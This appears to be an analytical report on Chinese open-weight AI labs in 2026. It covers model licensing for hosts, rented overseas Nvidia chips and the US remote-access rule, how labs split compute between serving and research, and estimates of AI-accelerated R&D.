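Hosting terms have tightened as the models have improved. In July 2025 Moonshot added one condition to the permissive MIT licence for Kimi K2, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

The K3 licence is stricter than K2's. According to Exploring ChatGPT, a company that sells access to K3 must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. K2's revenue threshold was 12 times as high, and companies that passed it had to display a label instead of negotiating a contract. Fireworks earns about 50 times K3's threshold. Companies that use K3 internally still pay nothing, as Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* explains.

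Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft has disclosed a revenue-sharing deal and the American cloud company DigitalOcean has confirmed a commercial agreement, but neither gave a percentage. If the same terms apply to K3.1 Pro, Moonshot would earn about 27 cents per million tokens from a 30% share of Fireworks' average price, without using any of its own chips.

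Other Chinese labs are moving toward similar terms. Alibaba was preparing them for Qwen3.8 Max in August. *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, from Old Zhang's AI Learning, lists two stricter cases.

| Model | What a company needs in order to host it |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Large products must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | An agreement with Moonshot, above $20 million in yearly revenue |
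| Qwen3.8 Max (planned terms) | Major commercial users share revenue |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Written permission for any commercial use |
| Qwen 3.6-Plus | Nobody else can host it, because Alibaba kept the weights |

Stricter licence terms bring a lab more money per token but give hosts a reason to choose a rival's model. DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models have mostly had licences that allow unrestricted commercial use.

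### What hosting doesn't give the developer

Even when the lab gets a 30% share, the host keeps most of the revenue. Open weights also limit how far a lab can raise its own prices, because customers can switch to a host that runs the same model. DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold on 16 August, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. Losing some customers this way partly helps a lab that is short of chips, because it reduces the demand on them.

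The developer also loses information about how people use its model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that distribution has become a source of capability, because labs now improve models by reinforcement learning on realistic tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI can learn from the people who use Claude Code and Codex to solve problems at work. When K3 fails at a task for a Fireworks customer, Moonshot normally has no record of it. If the argument is right, this is the most serious drawback of relying on hosts, since it would widen the gap on the long, varied tasks where followers already lag.

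The host also affects the quality of the answers. It decides how coarsely to round the weights, how much text to accept and how many users to put in a batch, and a customer who gets poor answers may blame the model. The harness affects quality as well, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. In Mozilla's survey, developers brought open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and Mozilla attributes the difference to tooling rather than ability. Frontier labs sell a finished product that includes security certifications.

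Hosts' chips don't run the developer's experiments either. The developer gains research compute only when customers move to a host and free some of the developer's own chips. The gain depends on how many customers leave, and Moonshot has a strong incentive to keep the profitable ones. Chan told Scientific American that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and API access while others host K3.

### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

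Until November 2026, American export controls covered the sale of chips to Chinese companies much more clearly than the rental of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, confirmed in May guidance that exporters need a licence to supply chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the controls did not clearly cover a Malaysian company that bought the chips and rented them to the same customer.

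Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent this way. ChinaTalk's median estimate is about a million H100-equivalents, more than a third of China's total, which would make renting their largest source. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million and notes that providers don't appear to report the figure even to the US government. The upper figure is more a ceiling than an estimate, since it is roughly what could remain of American cloud companies' 16 million or so H100-equivalents after American labs have taken their share.

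The best-documented cases are in Malaysia. Michael Parekh (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, writes that ByteDance is the main tenant for about $2.5 billion of hardware at Aolani Cloud and reportedly accounts for nearly 70% of the business of another operator, DayOne. Alibaba planned to use Nvidia servers at a third site. At $40,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy Aolani about 62,000 B300s, or 240,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the money goes to servers and networking, so the true number is lower, but even half would exceed the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger.

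Companies use these sites for both training and serving. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia, and Fudzilla reported that Chinese groups also serve their overseas customers from there. The known large tenants are rich companies with their own cloud businesses. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) describes Reuters reporting that smaller labs were still considering such deals in November. Rented capacity may therefore help Moonshot or Zhipu much less than the national total suggests.

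### The remote-access rule

Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to map how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips after Kimi K3 came out. The bureau's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

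"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which works out to about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore around 760 H100s, or just over four GB200 racks. By the earlier estimate, Moonshot's API traffic in June needed about 18 racks.

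The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part as long as they file monthly reports. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those without a licence by then face "future export restrictions", which would mainly threaten their supply of new chips rather than force them to disconnect customers.

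The threshold should limit training more than inference, because requests from different users are independent and a few racks can run a model of K3's size. A lab could rent four racks at each of many sites. BIS anticipated this and counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. It is less clear whether sites owned by unrelated companies would count as linked if the lab itself decides where to send each request. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may train at home and run inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

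The market reacted before any licence decisions. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that sum would rent about 240,000 chips for three years, close to a quarter of the number ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent.

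The rule could still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Congress may go further. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over rented computing, and the law firm Freshfields notes that Congress could attach it to the yearly defence bill. For now, a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues.

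None of this appears to stop Fireworks from hosting Kimi. Fireworks sells computing to its own customers, not to Moonshot, and a licence fee probably doesn't change that. The rule would cover a host that ran Moonshot's own API on Moonshot's behalf, because it applies to compute provided "to or for" a Chinese company, directly or indirectly.

### Withheld weights and a possible ban

Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights, and that the company says the model rivals the best American ones. Withholding the weights lets Alibaba keep the revenue, the usage data and control over quality, but it can serve the model only on chips it owns or rents. Alibaba is better placed to do this than Moonshot because it owns one of China's largest clouds. But Alibaba Cloud was rationing access in the spring, and the new rule makes it harder to add capacity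 abroad. Withholding weights makes most sense for a lab that has enough chips to serve customers who would otherwise go to another host.

An American ban on Chinese open weights would remove this option. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. Interconnects considers such bans impossible in practice because training a strong model costs little compared with deploying it at scale, so some other country would train and publish one.

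The argument for open weights is stronger on whether the models would exist than on whether there would be enough capacity to run them. A government can't recall weights already downloaded, but it could order a few large cloud companies to stop selling access. Few users could run K3 themselves because it needs dozens of linked chips. American companies own about 80% of the world's advanced AI computing power, so hosts elsewhere would have to serve K3 from the rest, some of which is in China and already overloaded.

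A ban only on payments to Moonshot might have much the same effect on K3. Large hosts need an agreement with the company, so they could be left unable to offer the model legally, while DeepSeek's models would stay available under the MIT licence. Interconnected similarly argues that Moonshot has taken on a new political risk by using the licence to ask American companies for money.

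## Does a shortage of inference compute slow a lab's next model?

A lab that serves its models itself has to divide its chips between customers and researchers, so a shortage of serving capacity this year could lead to a weaker model next year. When a customer moves from Moonshot to a host such as Fireworks, Moonshot can use the freed chips to develop its next model.

### How labs divide their chips

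Labs use chips to serve users, run experiments, train the models they release and, increasingly, run AI agents that help with research. The same Nvidia servers can do all of this, and labs move them between jobs, as DeepSeek did at night in February 2025.

Experiments probably take most of the compute that labs spend on research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their R&D compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so Denain and Wu could make the same comparison for them. They calculated the cost of each training run from the number of operations it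 took:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share on final training runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

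MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is about 12%. Zhipu's total leaves out the hardware the company owns.

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and used less than a third of it to serve customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Anthropic was rationing its subscribers during those months, so it could have served more of them by doing less research.

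These labs also have far more compute to divide. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceX's AI lab 600,000. The DeepMind figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google uses its chips for many other things. The OpenAI figure is firmer, because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres have. OpenAI alone had about 60% as much compute as ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese companies had at about the same date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will roughly quadruple their compute in 2026, while China's supply was recently growing 2.3-fold a year.

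### Reinforcement learning needs a lot of inference

In the first stage of training, a model learns from existing text, and the chips can process many tokens in parallel. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own training material. It attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a program or another model grades the attempt. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model writes each attempt one token at a time, as it does when serving a customer.

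Chips therefore spend much of their time waiting for memory. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak arithmetic speed in ordinary training and 5–20% in reinforcement learning (1–10% in their appendix). At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800, 10^24 operations cost about $2.2 million at 25% of peak speed and $5.6 million at 10%.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab trains a model on 100,000 tasks, with 64 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt. One pass through the tasks takes 128 billion tokens, about as many as OpenAI's agents wrote while working on Navier–Stokes. Ten passes take 1.28 trillion. The large cluster in the earlier examples, which generates a million tokens per second, would need 15 days to write them, and the small one would need 148 days. If customers used half of the small cluster, the job would take almost ten months, and the lab would have to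 cut it short or release the model late.

Reinforcement learning suits a follower's hardware better than ordinary training does. No user is waiting for the answers, so the lab can use large batches, which produce far more tokens per chip, and can run much of the work when customer demand is low. Chips with good memory bandwidth but slow arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H20, can generate the model's attempts at training problems. But these chips are also the best for serving customers, so the two uses compete whenever demand is high.

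### What Chinese researchers say

Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers already took up most of his company's compute. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), he said American labs had ten to a hundred times more compute and used much of it for next-generation research, while Chinese labs were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand".

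If Lin is right, the gap in research compute is much wider than the gap in total compute. Suppose an American lab has ten times as many chips as a Chinese lab and uses two thirds of them for R&D, while the Chinese lab can spare only a fifth. The American lab then has about 33 times as much compute for research. Denain and Wu's figures show gaps of similar size. OpenAI spent 23 times as much on R&D compute as Zhipu and 35 times as much as MiniMax, though the figures cover different periods.

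Lin was in a position to know how Alibaba used its chips, but he gave no figures, and the leader of a model team has an obvious reason to ask for more chips. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, said at the same event that the gap with the United States might be widening because American labs had many unreleased models. He had no incentive to say so just after his company's shares went on sale. But unreleased models show only that the gap is larger than public benchmarks suggest. To show that it is widening, Tang would need evidence that American labs are holding back more than they used to.

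Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful and thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. He said Chinese labs were expert at getting the most out of a few chips but were unwilling to take risks on a new paradigm. More chips wouldn't necessarily fix that, although a failed experiment sets a lab back less if it has chips to spare.

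By November 2026, news outlets were reporting actual delays. Caixin's Chinese site, 财新网, wrote that compute limits were slowing model releases and that several labs were looking for growth in harnesses and application suites instead. Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Alibaba expected its cloud growth to slow over the coming year and not return to its earlier pace until 2028. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blamed the American chip controls.

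Tencent's announcement is the strongest of this evidence, because a company has little reason to invent a delay to its own product. It is weaker evidence of the cause, since models also run late for technical reasons. Moonshot, by contrast, released a new model every three months (K2.6 in April, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October) in a year when it was short of chips for its customers. It may have kept to that schedule partly by turning customers away.

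### Ten times the chips, ten times the researchers

As AI agents do more of the research, a lab's research labour also depends more on its inference compute. Epoch AI noted in April that frontier labs can run more copies of the best models on their own research than their competitors can, but called the gains so far "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

A small amount of help from agents takes few chips. At the $300 a day that some Apple engineers may spend, one person can buy about 25 million output tokens of Kimi K2.6, enough to keep eight agents writing around the clock at 35 tokens per second each. Serving that many tokens to each of a lab's 1,000 researchers would take two or three GB200 racks based on Epoch AI's estimates, or about nine based on SemiAnalysis' measurements, and any of the followers could spare that many.

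If each researcher directed 800 agents, the lab would need between 230 and 900 racks. At the upper end, the racks would have about twice the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger. A shortage of chips therefore limits this kind of research only when agents do far more of the work than people, and a lab using a larger model reaches that limit sooner.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt for the speed at which a lab improves its software:

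speed ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour includes people and agents, and R&D compute means the chips that run experiments. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 human researchers and equally good models, but one has ten times as many chips. The table shows how fast the lab with more chips moves relative to the other as agents do more of the work.

| Work done by agents at the larger lab | At the smaller lab | Ratio of total labour | Relative speed with equal experiments | Relative speed with ten times the experiments |
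|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Equal to 1,000 researchers | Equal to 100 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Equal to 10,000 researchers | Equal to 1,000 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 7.2 |

Without agents, the larger lab's only advantage is in experiments. As agents take over the work, its labour advantage approaches ten to one, and the same difference in chips matters more. In reality, the larger lab's overall advantage would probably be greater, because its agents would run on a stronger model.

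### Experiments or labour

The formula assumes that extra labour always speeds up research by the same proportion, however few experiments a lab can run. Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of labour can make up for scarce compute. When it is below 1, each input limits what the other can achieve, and when it is close to 0 the scarcer one sets the pace. A more general formula, which becomes Greenblatt's when σ is 1, is

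speed ∝ (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The next table uses this formula to show how much a lab's research speeds up when labour increases and compute for experiments stays the same.

| σ | 5.5 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 35 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The value of σ matters little for modest amounts of extra labour but a great deal for very large amounts, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for AI research using two models, which give opposite answers. In the baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes. In the alternative, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was close to 0. Both estimates are uncertain because they rely on little data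 about research compute and wages.

A lab with few chips is at a disadvantage whether σ is high or low. If σ is high, the frontier lab can pull ahead by running more agents. If σ is close to 0, agents add little, but the lab that can run more experiments is still faster. A follower should use spare chips to run agents if σ is high and to test ideas if it is low.

More agents also don't help with work that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to get done. More efficient AI models give a lab more AI labour per chip, while more capable ones reduce the share of tasks that need a human. A follower with a weaker model would therefore need humans for a larger share of tasks, and running more copies wouldn't shrink that share. The paper's model leaves out experimental compute, but *The Economics of Recursive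 Self-Improvement* (2026) includes it, treating human labour, experimental compute, inference compute and training compute as separate bottlenecks.

### What METR found

Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal performance data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

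The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

If the doubling is real, agents must have increased labour by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) estimates the increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms in turn depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't rise,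 labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raised the figure to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

Tadepalli disputes the assumption about experiments because a lab whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. In his formula, doubling the speed of software progress takes 3.5 times the labour if R&D compute stays the same, but only twice the labour if R&D compute also doubles. He concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but training compute is separate from the compute used for experiments.

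Tadepalli's account is plausible, given how quickly Anthropic has been adding chips. Epoch AI cited reports that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, which fits the $8.9 billion in Anthropic's filing. If he is right, a follower that obtained equally good agents now would get much less out of them, because it couldn't expand its experiments as much.

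METR's later tests of public models suggest which parts of research can be handed to agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that take people far longer than those in METR's original tests, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models were strong at coding, where a program can check the answer, and weaker where the work took judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

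A lab with ten times as many agents can write and run many more experiments, but people still have to choose most of the good ones. For now, that helps labs that are trying to catch up, because they are much shorter of chips than of talented people. This advantage may not last. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share prospectus as making AI that improves AI its core business plan.

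### The case that followers need fewer experiments

A follower doesn't have to discover everything for itself. OpenAI spent about 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 on work other than the final training runs. If a follower could learn the results of that work without repeating any of it, it could match those runs with about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, which would make up for a tenfold shortage.

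Followers sometimes come close to a leader's results quickly and with fewer resources. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information. Followers also have a better idea of where to look once they know that something is possible.

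The company accounts give this argument only weak support. If followers could skip most experiments, they should put a larger share of their R&D compute into final training runs. MiniMax does, at 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%, but most of the difference disappears when Hailuo is excluded. Zhipu's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu consider data from three companies, with wide error bars, too little to settle the question. Both followers' budgets were also far less than a tenth of OpenAI's. Even if MiniMax had put its whole $141 million into final runs, it would have spent less than a third of the $480 million OpenAI spent on them.

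Copying also depends on what leading labs disclose. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

### How long a lead lasts

If followers catch up mostly by copying, a lead lasts about as long as it takes them to learn a method and train a model with it. Epoch AI's example of a three-month training run gives a rough minimum. The lead wouldn't grow in months just because frontier labs had more chips. But if the frontier were moving twice as fast, a four-month lead would cover as much progress as eight months used to.

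If each lab mostly has to make its own progress, the lead grows. Suppose a follower starts four months behind and advances half as fast as the frontier. After a year it has made only six months of frontier progress, so it is ten months behind. If research depends mainly on experiments, how fast the follower falls behind depends on the gap in R&D compute. It could slow this by moving chips from serving customers to R&D, but it would lose revenue it may need to buy more chips. If research depends mainly on AI labour, the lead could grow faster every year, because the leader would have better models to do its research.

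The record up to 2025 fits best with followers copying the frontier. In the example with no agents, the lab with ten times the compute improved its software 2.8 times as fast as the other lab. A follower improving at that relative speed without copying would fall almost eight months further behind every year, or about two years over three years. Chinese models averaged only seven months behind from 2023 to 2025, often with less than a tenth of the frontier's compute budget.

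Agents did little of the research in those years, however. METR dates the faster pace at Anthropic to about October 2025, and the followers' lag has not clearly changed since then. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose slightly in early 2026, but by Raschka's measure Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at its release than Kimi K3 was.
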